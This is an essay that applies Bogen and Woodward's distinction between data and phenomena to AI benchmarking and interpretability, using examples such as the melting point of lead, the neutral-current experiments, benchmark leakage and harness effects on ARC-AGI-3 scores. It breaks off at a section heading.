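# Bogen and Woodward's Distinction between Data and Phenomena, Applied to AI Evaluation and Interpretability

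## Data, phenomena and theories

In *Saving the Phenomena*, the philosophers of science James Bogen and James Woodward (1988) distinguished data from phenomena and argued that scientific theories explain phenomena but typically do not explain data. Data are the records that a measurement or experiment produces, such as thermometer readings, photographs of particle tracks, or a patient's answers on a memory test. Phenomena are the stable features of the world for which these records are evidence, such as the melting point of a metal or people's tendency to remember the end of a list better than its middle. Tests of AI models also produce records, but the people who run the tests usually want to know what the model can do or how it works inside.

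### What theories explain

Bogen and Woodward argued against the view that theories predict and explain what we observe. The classic version of this view came from logical positivism, a twentieth-century movement that tied scientific claims closely to experience. The positivists held that scientists test a theory by deducing sentences about observable things from it. By 1988 few philosophers still accepted positivism in full, but many of its critics kept its central idea. They argued, for example, that electrons are observable, which matters only if a thing must be observable to be scientifically respectable.

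The main example, the melting of lead at 327 °C, came from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), which listed it among the laws about observable things. But nobody observes that law. A chemist puts powdered lead in a thin tube with a temperature sensor fixed to the outside, and notes the reading when the tube changes colour. The readings scatter because the sensor is never at quite the same temperature as the sample, the observer never catches the first instant of melting, and samples differ in purity. Suppose five readings are 327.1, 327.9, 327.4, 327.7 and 327.4 °C. Their mean is 327.5 °C, which differs from every one of the readings.

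The five readings are data, and the melting point, about 327.5 °C, is the phenomenon. A theory of how electrons bind lead atoms together can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but not why the second reading was 327.9 °C, because that reading also depended on the sensor, the tube and the observer's attention.

Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, put this into a formula:

dᵢ = f(M, uᵢ)

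Here dᵢ is the i-th reading, M is the melting point, and uᵢ is everything else that influenced that reading. In the simplest case the other influences just add to M, so that dᵢ = M + uᵢ, and the mean of n readings equals M plus the mean of the uᵢ. If the uᵢ are independent of one another, similar in size and as likely to be positive as negative, they tend to cancel. If their standard deviation is σ, the mean of the readings typically misses M by about σ/√n, which shrinks as n grows. For the five invented readings, the estimated error is about 0.14 °C. The chemist can estimate M without knowing any of the uᵢ, but she would have to know u₂ to explain the second reading.

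All this depends on the assumptions about the uᵢ. If the sensor reads two degrees high every time, the mean converges to M + 2, and more readings make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Ruling out such an offset requires methods other than averaging.

The offset also helps answer an objection that Clark Glymour raised in 2000. *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* (Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, 2025) reports his view that the distinction is unnecessary, because either it merely renames the statistician's distinction between a sample and a population, or statistical inference can do without it. The charge of renaming seems right for a perfect thermometer. But the population of all readings that a faulty thermometer would give has a mean of M + 2, and lead still melts at M. Someone who knew that whole population would still have to take a further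 step to get from the readings to the phenomenon.

Bogen and Woodward meant "explain" in a demanding sense. A systematic explanation shows in detail how a fact depends on general principles or mechanisms, and preferably connects it to other facts that had seemed unrelated. For example, Maxwell and Boltzmann made assumptions about how molecules move and collide, and derived an approximation to the gas laws from them. Just stating that gases obey these laws because of their molecules would not be enough. Bogen and Woodward did not object to a looser use of the word, in which the melting of the lead explains a reading simply by being one of its causes. Their claim is therefore narrower than the slogan "theories do not explain data" suggests. Woodward's 1989 wording, which Norelli and colleagues quote, is more careful: one can justifiably trust data as evidence "without being in a position to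 explain or derive facts about the data".

### How to recognise a phenomenon

For Bogen and Woodward, a phenomenon can be an object, an event, a process or a state. It must have a manageably small number of causes, which can come together in many different settings. That is why a phenomenon recurs outside the laboratory where researchers found it, and why different procedures can detect it through quite different data.

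In 1973, physicists at two laboratories detected weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction in which particles exchange no electric charge. At CERN in Geneva, the data were about 290,000 photographs of tracks in a bubble chamber, of which roughly 100 counted as evidence. At the American laboratory NAL, the data were patterns of discharge in electronic detectors, and 8 of the roughly 330 records from the crucial run counted as evidence. The photographs and the discharge patterns have almost nothing in common as records.

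A case from neuropsychology is closer to AI testing. Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber each gave card-sorting, search and orientation tasks to patients with frontal lobe damage. Milner's patients had been injured by surgery and Teuber's by gunshot wounds. Milner concluded that the damage makes it hard to drop a failing strategy, while Teuber attributed the results to a fault in the coordination of movement and sensation. They disagreed about which phenomenon the test scores were evidence of. Bogen and Woodward advise looking beyond these tasks, because if the frontal lobes have a distinctive function, it should appear across a variety of tests and in everyday behaviour.

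Bogen and Woodward warn that if an alleged phenomenon is detectable only in one very specialised body of data, or if its characteristics vary greatly with the details of the procedure, there is reason to suspect an artefact, an apparent effect that the instrument or procedure itself produces. This doesn't prove that the phenomenon is an artefact, since neutral currents would have been just as real if CERN had owned the only suitable equipment.

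Bogen and Woodward wrote in 1988 that phenomena are in most cases unobservable, but Woodward withdrew this claim in 2011. The withdrawal does little to weaken the distinction, which depends on what produces the data and what theories explain, not on what humans can perceive. The correction is useful for AI because someone who watches a model hold a long conversation in Finnish is, in an ordinary sense, watching it exercise a capability.

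### The vocabulary of AI testing

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Training on examples sets the constants in this arithmetic, which are called weights. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and an answer is marked correct if it exactly matches the reference answer. The benchmark score summarizes the results, usually as an average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes computing an error for each item and dividing the sum by the number of items. A capability is what the model can reliably do under stated conditions, regardless of its score on one test.

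Researchers also look inside the network. An activation is a number that the network computes while turning an input into an output. An attribution is a score for how much some part of the input or the network contributed to the output. For an image classifier, an attribution map can mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a map shows which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them.

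A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a topic or a grammatical property. They look for patterns rather than single units because a single unit of the network often responds to several things with no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the pattern must help predict where the concept is present and make a causal difference to it. Under that definition, calling something a feature already makes a claim about a phenomenon. The looser definition leaves that claim open until there is evidence for it, so it is safer to use when the question is what the evidence supports.

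A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Take a list of activations h. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds from z an approximation ĥ of the original. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

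‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a great many inputs. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, so it favours using few features, and λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for that. Nothing in the formula concerns meaning. People, or other models, label the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly.

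### Three levels for AI models

The first column of this table follows Bogen and Woodward. The other two columns extend their scheme to AI models and do not come from their papers.

| Level | Lead | Testing what a model does | Studying a model's inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Thermometer readings | Results on single test items | Activations on particular inputs |
| Phenomenon | The melting point, about 327.5 °C | A capability | What the model represents |
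| Explanation | Theory of electron bonds | An account of why the model has the capability | The mechanism that produces and uses the representation |

The table has no separate row for the benchmark score or the mean of the thermometer readings because both are calculations on data. They may or may not be good estimates of the phenomenon in the second row. Attributions are also calculations on data. So are the features that a sparse autoencoder returns, at least until there is evidence that the model itself relies on them.

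The comparison with lead is imperfect because one can, in principle, rerun a neural network's arithmetic and derive every activation and answer, whereas nobody can reconstruct all the small disturbances behind the second thermometer reading. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a position paper, grants that a network's full mathematical expression is in a sense a perfect explanation of anything it does, but calls that explanation trivial and ad hoc. Bogen and Woodward gave two reasons for not seeking systematic explanations of data: they are often impossible to construct, and they would have little scientific value. The first reason mostly doesn't apply to AI models, but the second still does, because the billions of multiplications behind one correct answer do not by themselves show whether the model will get the next problem right.

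### One model, a family or a method

A claim about the melting point of lead applies to all lead, but the scope of a claim about AI models is not obvious. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) advises benchmark makers to specify the scope of the phenomenon they measure, meaning which aspects of it the test covers and which it leaves out. Claims also differ in whether they concern one trained model, a family of related models, or a training method, and evidence for one kind of claim can be nearly worthless for another.

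A phenomenon can be specific to a single model. Bogen and Woodward counted the rate at which the sun emits neutrinos as a phenomenon, even though the sun is only one star. Evidence for a claim about one model comes from giving that model more items, reworded items and different kinds of test. Barez and colleagues point out that if the developer changes the weights, the old results describe a previous snapshot and no longer the model in use.

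A claim about a model family needs results from several of its models, preferably of different sizes. Testing one model on a thousand more items is not a substitute. Researchers disagree about how far findings about one model's internals apply to other models. According to the same survey, evidence supports the view that separately trained models develop similar patterns of computation. The evidence that they also share internal representations is weaker, and recent studies have found it fragile.

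To test a claim about a training method, researchers have to repeat the training. They have to train several models with the method and several without it, and vary the random starting point and the examples. If one model trained by a new method beats one trained by an old method on a large benchmark, the test may establish beyond doubt which model is better at those problems, but the difference may be due to chance in training rather than to the method. Another claim at this level is that some networks "grok", meaning that they rather suddenly begin to do well on new examples long after they have memorised their training examples. The same position paper finds little evidence that grokking and several other well-known effects appear in real-world applications. These effects can be perfectly repeatable in the settings where researchers found them and still have a narrow range.

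### How far the distinction has travelled

Searches of preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found no work that applies Bogen and Woodward's distinction by name to what a benchmark score or an activation shows about a model. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the 1988 paper as part of a rich philosophical literature on data, but add that this literature has not dealt with benchmarking.

Norelli and colleagues come closest, but they ask a different question. They accept the distinction but dispute the claim that data and theories are not directly related. In one of their cases, a network learned from scans of lung nodules and then predicted which new nodules were malignant. Researchers built it largely from data and checked its predictions against further data, without first identifying a phenomenon in between. The argument has some force against the strong reading of Bogen and Woodward's 1988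 paper. But it depends on counting a trained network as a theory, and Norelli and colleagues concede that the network's predictions are more like simulated data than data proper. Their network serves as a theory of tumours, whereas the model in the table above is the thing being studied, like the lead in Bogen and Woodward's melting-point example.

Other authors use "phenomenon" in a sense that does not come from Bogen and Woodward. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and called what each one is meant to measure its phenomenon. For GSM8K, this is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Their framework is construct validity, the question in psychological testing of whether a test measures what its makers intend. They describe phenomena as abstract concepts, whereas for Bogen and Woodward phenomena belong to the world. The difference matters because a concept such as intelligence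 may pick out one stable feature of a model, several, or none. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) is closer to Bogen and Woodward's 1988 usage. In its account, researchers first identify a phenomenon, then continue to use the model's behaviour as data about the mechanism behind it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the related terms performance and competence. A model may be competent at a task but perform badly because an auxiliary factor interferes. In Woodward's notation, which they do not use, competence would be M and the auxiliary factor would be part of uᵢ. If the same factor interferes with every item, it acts like the thermometer that always reads two degrees high, and a longer test will not remove its effect.

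## How data come to support a claim about a phenomenon

Averaging does not remove an error that affects every reading in the same way, so experimenters need other ways to decide whether their data are reliable, that is, whether the phenomenon and not something else accounts for the data. Bogen and Woodward argued that scientists can establish that data are reliable, and usually do, without explaining them systematically. On their view, physicists can trust a photograph of particle tracks without first deriving it step by step from theory. They weren't writing about AI, but if they are right, nobody needs a full account of why a neural network gave a certain answer before using that answer as evidence.

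CERN's photographs were produced by a bubble chamber, a tank of superheated liquid in which a charged particle leaves a trail of bubbles. Donald Glaser invented the chamber in 1952–53. Heat from the passing particle forms the bubbles, though Glaser and others at first attributed them to electrical repulsion. According to Woodward, a correct detailed theory arrived only in 1958. By then physicists had been drawing justified conclusions from the tracks for several years.

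Having an explanation doesn't guarantee reliability either. A mechanic may know exactly why a balance reads too high, but the balance is still faulty. In 1983, physicists at CERN looking for two very rare particles, the W and Z bosons, understood how these could leave traces in a bubble chamber. But they would have had to find one photograph among many millions, so they used electronic detectors instead.

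### Neutrons that look like neutral currents

To search for weak neutral currents, physicists at CERN fired a beam of neutrinos into a large bubble chamber. Neutrinos have no electric charge and pass through almost everything, but occasionally one strikes a proton or neutron in the liquid and produces a short shower of tracks. In the kind of collision physicists already knew about, the neutrino turns into a muon, a charged particle that leaves a long straight track. In a neutral-current collision, it remains a neutrino and leaves no track. The physicists therefore looked for showers without a muon, and found roughly 100 candidate photographs.

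A stray neutron can produce the same picture. Neutrinos from the beam also hit the equipment around the chamber and knock neutrons out of it. A neutron has no charge, so it enters the liquid without leaving a track, and if it strikes a proton or another neutron, it produces a shower with no muon. This makes neutrons a confounding factor, a cause that produces data like those the phenomenon would produce. Nobody could calculate from basic theory how many of these neutrons there were, because the calculation required details of the beam and the equipment that the physicists could not measure, and a theory of the strong nuclear force that did not yet exist.

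Physicists ran computer simulations of neutrons travelling through the equipment. Each simulation rested on debatable assumptions, but different assumptions led to similar upper limits on the number of neutron events. An upper limit was enough, because if neutrons can account for at most B of 100 candidates, then at least 100 − B have some other cause, even if nobody can tell which ones. This argument persuaded many of the physicists, but not all.

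They also looked at where the candidates lay in the chamber. Neutrons rarely travel far through the liquid, so their collisions should cluster near the walls, while neutrino collisions should be spread about evenly. The candidates were spread fairly evenly through most of the chamber, including the centre, which was evidence for neutrinos that didn't depend on estimating the number of neutrons.

At the American laboratory, NAL, the main worry was that muons were going undetected. A front detector recorded the showers, and a rear detector behind four feet of iron recorded the muons. If a muon flew off at a wide angle, it could miss the rear detector, and an ordinary collision would then look like a neutral current. The group's simulations suggested that such misses could not account for every event without a recorded muon, but several members distrusted the simulations. To catch more muons,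 the group moved the rear detector closer and replaced the iron with 13 inches of steel.

The neutral currents then seemed to disappear. Many in the group concluded that there were none, which caused great anxiety among the physicists at CERN, who had already announced the discovery. Woodward reports that particles from the showers were getting through the thinner shield, and the rear detector was registering them as muons. The group took some time to find the mistake and change its mind again.

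The agreement between the two laboratories is good evidence because their likely errors had unrelated sources: stray neutrons in a bubble chamber in Geneva and muons that missed a detector in Illinois. But the two groups were not wholly independent, since the Americans knew CERN was about to announce its result when they first decided they had found neutral currents.

The simplest way to deal with a confounding factor is often to keep it out. The physicist Ray Davis counted neutrinos from the sun with a tank of cleaning fluid, in which a neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. Cosmic rays can produce the same argon, so he put the tank a mile underground. At the surface, they would have produced so much argon that correcting for it by calculation would have been practically impossible, even with a good theory of cosmic rays.

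### Testing the instrument

In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's in Vienna disagreed about whether carbon and some other elements emit protons when alpha particles strike them. The evidence was tiny flashes on a screen, which trained observers counted through a microscope. The Cambridge group tested the observers and found that the Vienna observers kept reporting the flashes supposedly typical of protons even when a shield completely covered the source.

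Bogen and Woodward call this dramatic evidence of unreliability, and obtaining it required no theory of human vision. The test leaves open whether carbon emits protons, but it shows that the Vienna counts were no reason to think so, because the observers would have reported flashes whether or not it did.

Scientists had good reason to trust optical microscopes long before 1873, when Ernst Abbe worked out how microscopes form images. They could check whether an object also appeared when they used a different physical process to observe it, or whether it changed as expected when they manipulated the specimen. If they suspected a stain had created a structure, they could use a different stain or leave the specimen unstained.

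Repeating the same preparation is a much weaker check. Schindler's *Theory-laden experimentation* gives the example of mesosomes, apparent infoldings of the membrane that biologists saw in certain bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Laboratories kept reproducing them for years, but in the mid-1970s biologists concluded that the chemicals used to preserve the cells had produced them.

Another way to test an instrument is calibration, which means trying it on something already known. Davis worried that he was failing to recover some of the argon from his tank, so he released a known number of argon atoms into it, roughly as many as he expected the neutrinos to produce, and recovered them at the expected rate. When the CERN physicists restarted their equipment in 1983 to look for the Z boson, they first detected W bosons, which they had discovered the year before, and found that these had the right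 mass. This gave them a reason to trust the apparatus when it produced candidates for the Z. Calibration is most convincing when the known effect closely resembles the unknown one. If Davis had released a million times as many atoms, recovering them would have been much weaker evidence that he could recover a few.

### Sorting and counting

Physicists call the work of narrowing 290,000 photographs down to 100 data reduction. Laboratories often gave it to people with little training, and increasingly to computer programs that fitted possible paths to the tracks. The work required picking out the right photographs consistently, which others could check, but it didn't require understanding the theory of the particles or the physics of the chamber.

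Statistics can support an estimate, such as that of the melting point of lead, without an explanation of any single reading. Statistical considerations also influenced the choice of experiment at CERN and NAL. Many theorists wanted to look for neutrinos bouncing off electrons, a simple process that they understood well and that had little background, but it is very rare. If events occur independently, the random uncertainty in a count of N is about √N, which is 10 per cent for 100 events and 50 per cent for 4. The experimenters chose collisions with protons and neutrons, which they understood less well but expected to produce far more events. In Woodward's view, they had to choose between reliability and explanation here, and they preferred reliability.

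### Rejecting data without explaining them

Parapsychologists have collected data they regard as evidence of telepathy and telekinesis, the power to move things by thought. Critics object that the experiments do not rule out fraud, unconscious cues or chance, and that the results fail to repeat under strict controls. The supposed effects also tend to shrink as the measurements become more sensitive, whereas a real effect should become clearer.

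Critics of telepathy experiments usually cannot prove that anyone cheated, let alone describe how. The sociologist Trevor Pinch saw this as a weakness, because the parapsychologists had a unified explanation and the critics had only separate suspicions. Bogen and Woodward replied that only phenomena call for a unified explanation. Until sound experiments establish telepathy, there is no phenomenon to explain, and the data may well come from many unrelated mistakes.

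A critic still isn't justified in dismissing a result just by saying that something may have gone wrong. The neutron objection at CERN was good because it specified a cause with predictable effects, which the physicists could look for. Suspicions of fraud are often vaguer, so the case against parapsychology relies heavily on the failure to repeat the results.

### Evidence plus assumptions

In his 2011 restatement of the distinction, Woodward gave the general form of these inferences:

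evidence + substantive empirical assumptions → conclusion about the phenomenon

The evidence is the data, and the assumptions are claims about the world that could be false and that neither logic nor statistics guarantees. At CERN, the evidence was about 100 showers without muons, and the main assumption was that neutrons could not have produced them all. At NAL, the group assumed for a time that 13 inches of steel would stop everything except muons, and drew a false conclusion from genuine records. In Vienna, the physicists assumed that their observers saw proton flashes only when there were protons.

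In this schema, data never establish a phenomenon without further assumptions, and experimenters do most of their work testing those assumptions. An assumption can be quite limited. To use the positions of the showers as evidence, the CERN group had to assume that neutrons rarely reach the middle of the chamber, but they did not need to assume that any particular theory of neutral currents was true.

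### How much theory is needed

Schindler (2011), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, argues that scientists sometimes cannot judge whether their data are reliable without using the theory they are testing. One of his two cases is the discovery of neutral currents. Galison's *How the first neutral-current experiments ended*, the history on which Bogen and Woodward relied, lends him some support. Neither of the two experimental groups had designed its experiment to look for neutral currents, and a widely used 1969 textbook had a section on their absence. At first the CERN group misclassified photographs of neutral-current events as neutron events. The two groups began to look seriously for neutral currents only after Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman had proved that theories of the kind that predict them are mathematically workable.

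Woodward accepts that inferences from data need assumptions, and that a theory can give people a reason to look for something. But he denies that the assumptions usually have to include the theory that explains the phenomenon. The episode at NAL seems to support him. The group knew what the new theory predicted and still concluded, for a while, that there were no neutral currents. A closer study of the shield, which did not assume that neutral currents exist, did much to change the group's mind.

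Schindler's later version of the objection is harder to answer. He argues that a well-supported theory guides decisions about when to stop looking for errors. When physicists reported in 2011 that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, most of their colleagues suspected a mistake because relativity had been so successful, and the team later found a badly connected cable. A result that agreed with relativity would have received less scrutiny. Schindler grants that errors in a welcome result may then survive, but points out that any decision to stop checking carries this risk. So the theory being tested can influence how thoroughly people check the premises of the inference, even if it is not one of them.

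Votsis (2010), in *Making Contact with Observations*, objects that theories do entail data once scientists add auxiliary assumptions, which connect the theory with what they observe. For lead, he starts from the melting point that theory predicts. He works out which averages would be good estimates of it, and then which sets of readings would have those averages. The actual reading belongs to at least one of these sets, so the theory and the auxiliary assumptions together entail a long "either–or" statement that includes it.

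The derivation is valid but yields very little, because almost any single reading can belong to a set with the right average if the other readings offset it. Woodward replies that deriving the actual reading would still require knowing the disturbances that affected it.

Votsis has better examples. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict a new planet at longitude 326°0′, and Johann Galle found Neptune at 326°57′. In 1819 Siméon-Denis Poisson derived from the wave theory of light that a disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle. He thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Theory guided where these observers looked, but Neptune and the bright spot are both phenomena in Bogen and Woodward's sense, since anyone with suitable equipment can find them again. Galle's figure is a datum, and Le Verrier's calculation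 did not yield that exact figure. Bogen and Woodward had already conceded that early astronomers' theories aimed to predict what people would see.

Some sciences derive data from theory as part of their normal method. Norelli and colleagues cite Greg Lusk's example of atmospheric measurements. Different mixtures of gases can produce nearly the same pattern of absorbed light, so scientists cannot identify the mixture from the pattern alone. They use a theory of how radiation passes through air to calculate the pattern that each possible mixture would produce, then compare it with the measured one. The calculation helps make the data usable as evidence. This is an exception to any claim that reliability never depends on deriving data, though Bogen and Woodward wrote only that data "typically cannot be predicted or systematically explained by theory".

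Norelli and colleagues think that machine learning makes such exceptions routine. Besides the network that learned to recognise malignant lung nodules, they discuss causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable has a probability for every combination of values of its direct causes, and the probability of a complete set of values is the product:

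P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

Researchers used an algorithm to learn causal relations between genetic changes and gene activity from a large database of tumours, and divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms. Norelli and colleagues consider the resulting models modest theories that, like the lung network, connect data to data without a phenomenon in between.

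This is a good argument against the claim that theories and data are never directly connected, but not against the distinction itself. A network of this kind predicts how often patients with a given type of tumour will have a given outcome. It does not predict everything that affected one patient's record, such as a mislabelled sample. A type of cancer with its own mechanism is a phenomenon by Bogen and Woodward's criteria, even if no one had identified it before the model was built.

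The lung network illustrates the 1988 thesis, although Norelli and colleagues do not present it that way. Malignant nodules tend to be larger, so a network could do well by measuring size alone. Researchers controlled for this confounding factor by giving the network malignant and benign nodules of matching sizes, and it could still tell them apart well. Norelli and colleagues admit that the network is a black box and that it isn't clear which features of the nodules it uses, but the test showed that it did not rely on size alone, without anyone explaining any of its individual predictions.

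## From benchmark scores to capabilities

A benchmark score, like the count of showers at CERN, supports a conclusion only when combined with assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out these assumptions step by step. They begin with the most modest conclusion, that the model will do about as well on new items of the same kind.

### From the test items to new items

Suppose a benchmark has n items. Item i has an input xᵢ and a reference answer yᵢ, and ℓ measures how far the model's output f(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. The empirical error is the average over the test items:

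R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a model that scores 80 per cent has an empirical error of 0.2. The expected error is the average over the whole population from which the items came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because that would take an unlimited supply of items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which R̂(f) is a good estimate of R(f). The items must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on them. They must be independent random draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, such as when a rough estimate is enough.

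Freiesleben and Zezulka's general formula is M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the conclusion. This is almost exactly Woodward's schema, in which evidence and empirical assumptions together support a conclusion about a phenomenon, though they arrived at it from the theory of psychological testing. Unlike Woodward's assumptions, which are claims about the world, some of theirs are partly conceptual, such as the assumption that a set of labelled photographs captures what people mean by classifying images.

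### Leaked items

The first condition often fails because test items leak into the training data. If a hypothetical model answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. If 100 of the items had leaked and the model got all of them right, then it got 700 of the other 900 right, or 77.8 per cent, which is still just inside the interval.

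With 10,000 items and the same share of leaked items, the score is again 80 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 79.2 to 80.8. The rate on the clean items is still 77.8 per cent, which the interval now excludes. The longer test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Leakage is a confounding factor, like the stray neutrons at CERN.

If the testers know which items leaked, they can drop those items. The 900 clean items of the shorter test give an interval of about 75.1 to 80.5 per cent, which is wider but centred on the right rate. If the testers know only that at most B items leaked, they can assume the worst case, in which the model answered all B correctly. Its rate on the other items is then at least (800 − B)/(1,000 − B), or 71.4 per cent for B = 300. The CERN physicists used their upper limit on neutron events in the same way.

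Another remedy is to collect new items. For years researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so they had many chances to adapt their models to it. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original method, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it. The ranking of the models stayed the same, and the drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models. The effects of adaptation should not shrink over time, so Recht's team attributed the drop instead to small differences in how the two sets of photographs were collected.

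### Where Glymour's objection holds

Glymour objects that the distinction between data and phenomena only renames the one between sample and population. He is right about expected error, because R(f) is by definition the mean of a population, and the test items are a sample from that population. Even the leaked items fit his account, since a statistician would call them a biased sample.

The objection is weaker when the conclusion goes further. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from one benchmark to other benchmarks extrapolation, and the step from benchmarks to a task in general conceptualisation. Extrapolation requires results to hold across related problems, data sources and scoring methods. Models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image benchmarks, but their absolute scores drop sharply even after small changes to the images. A claim that one model is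 better than another therefore has more support than a claim that either classifies images with 90 per cent accuracy.

Conceptualisation requires that the items and the marking rule represent the task. About a fifth of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, but each is given only one. To compensate, the ImageNet Challenge counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. A model that labels a photograph of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore gets full marks. Adding more photographs would not correct this, because the fault is in the marking rule.

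Someone defending Glymour could reply that the right population is all image-classification tasks, properly scored. But evaluators must first decide which tasks belong to that population and what counts as success, and they can't derive those decisions from sampling theory. For a broad ability such as legal reasoning, making those decisions takes most of the effort of measuring it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also want a theory of what such an ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and test items that the theory connects with it. Otherwise a test may miss part of the ability, or its results may depend on something irrelevant. They doubt that adequate theories exist for language models, partly because it is unclear whether anything in these models is comparable to human cognition.

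This is stricter than Bogen and Woodward's approach, under which chemists could establish the melting point of lead without a theory of electron bonds. It seems too strict for adding two-digit numbers, since anyone can say which problems count and what the right answers are. It seems about right for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, because people disagree about which tests would show it.

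### What a capability is

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models are agents. On this account, a model can have a capability without ever using it. A language model that refuses to answer a set of chemistry questions scores zero, but it may still be able to answer them, and even a complete record of its refusals would not show whether it can.

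Testing a capability requires choosing situations in which to use it and a standard of success. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The natural test is to show him some of each. If the testers use Yuan dynasty vases instead, his success is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The test should also resemble the conditions of use, so a model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies should be tested on many such reviews.

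They also identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat everything else as background conditions, including the instructions before the user's message, the rule for choosing each next word, and any outside programs that act on the output. So the phenomenon behind a benchmark score is what these weights would reliably achieve under stated conditions, and a capability claim that leaves out the conditions is incomplete.

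### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the conditions can matter. The ARC Prize foundation's benchmark consists of small computer games without instructions. The model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. A score of 70 per cent therefore does not mean the model finished 70 per cent of the games.

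In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

The setups differ in the harness, the software that passes inputs to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups for an earlier model, which scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent in them. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

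OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher figure, saying that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Constantin took the opposite view in the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), which in effect calls the score an artefact.

"Artefact" seems the wrong word for the higher score with the adapted harness. As ARC Prize describes it, this harness does not tell the model anything about the games. It keeps the model's own reasoning, which would be of little use if the model could not work out the rules. The results at different levels of reasoning effort also support this view. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 62.7 per cent at the highest effort to 38.6 at medium effort, while with the adapted one it stayed between 98.4 and 99.9. This is roughly what we would expect if the standard harness forces the model to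 redo work that it has lost. A further check, like the Cambridge test of the Vienna observers, would be to put a much weaker model in an equivalent harness. If that model also scored near 100 per cent, the high scores would be due to the harness rather than the model's ability.

The harness that Zeng and colleagues built is a more doubtful case. It has models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with the harness and 13.33 per cent without it. The weights were the same, but people had supplied part of the method. When a game scored below 80, the team also reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raises the average even when the two attempts differ only by luck. If the harness counts as a background condition, its contribution has to be limited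 in some way, since a harness that contained the solutions would give every model the capability.

GPT-6.2 Astra has two well-supported scores, 70.3 and 100 per cent, from two sets of conditions. Fable 5.2's 79 per cent is comparable with the 70.3, which puts Fable ahead. Comparing 79 with 100 would mix a difference between models with a difference between harnesses. For someone choosing a model, the relevant score is the one from the setup closest to how they will use it.

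Neither setup shows how far the ability extends beyond these games. ARC Prize wants the series to measure the remaining gap between AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person can. Treating scores as a measure of that gap is an ambitious conceptualisation inference. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), called the result impressive but thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

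### From one incident to a rate

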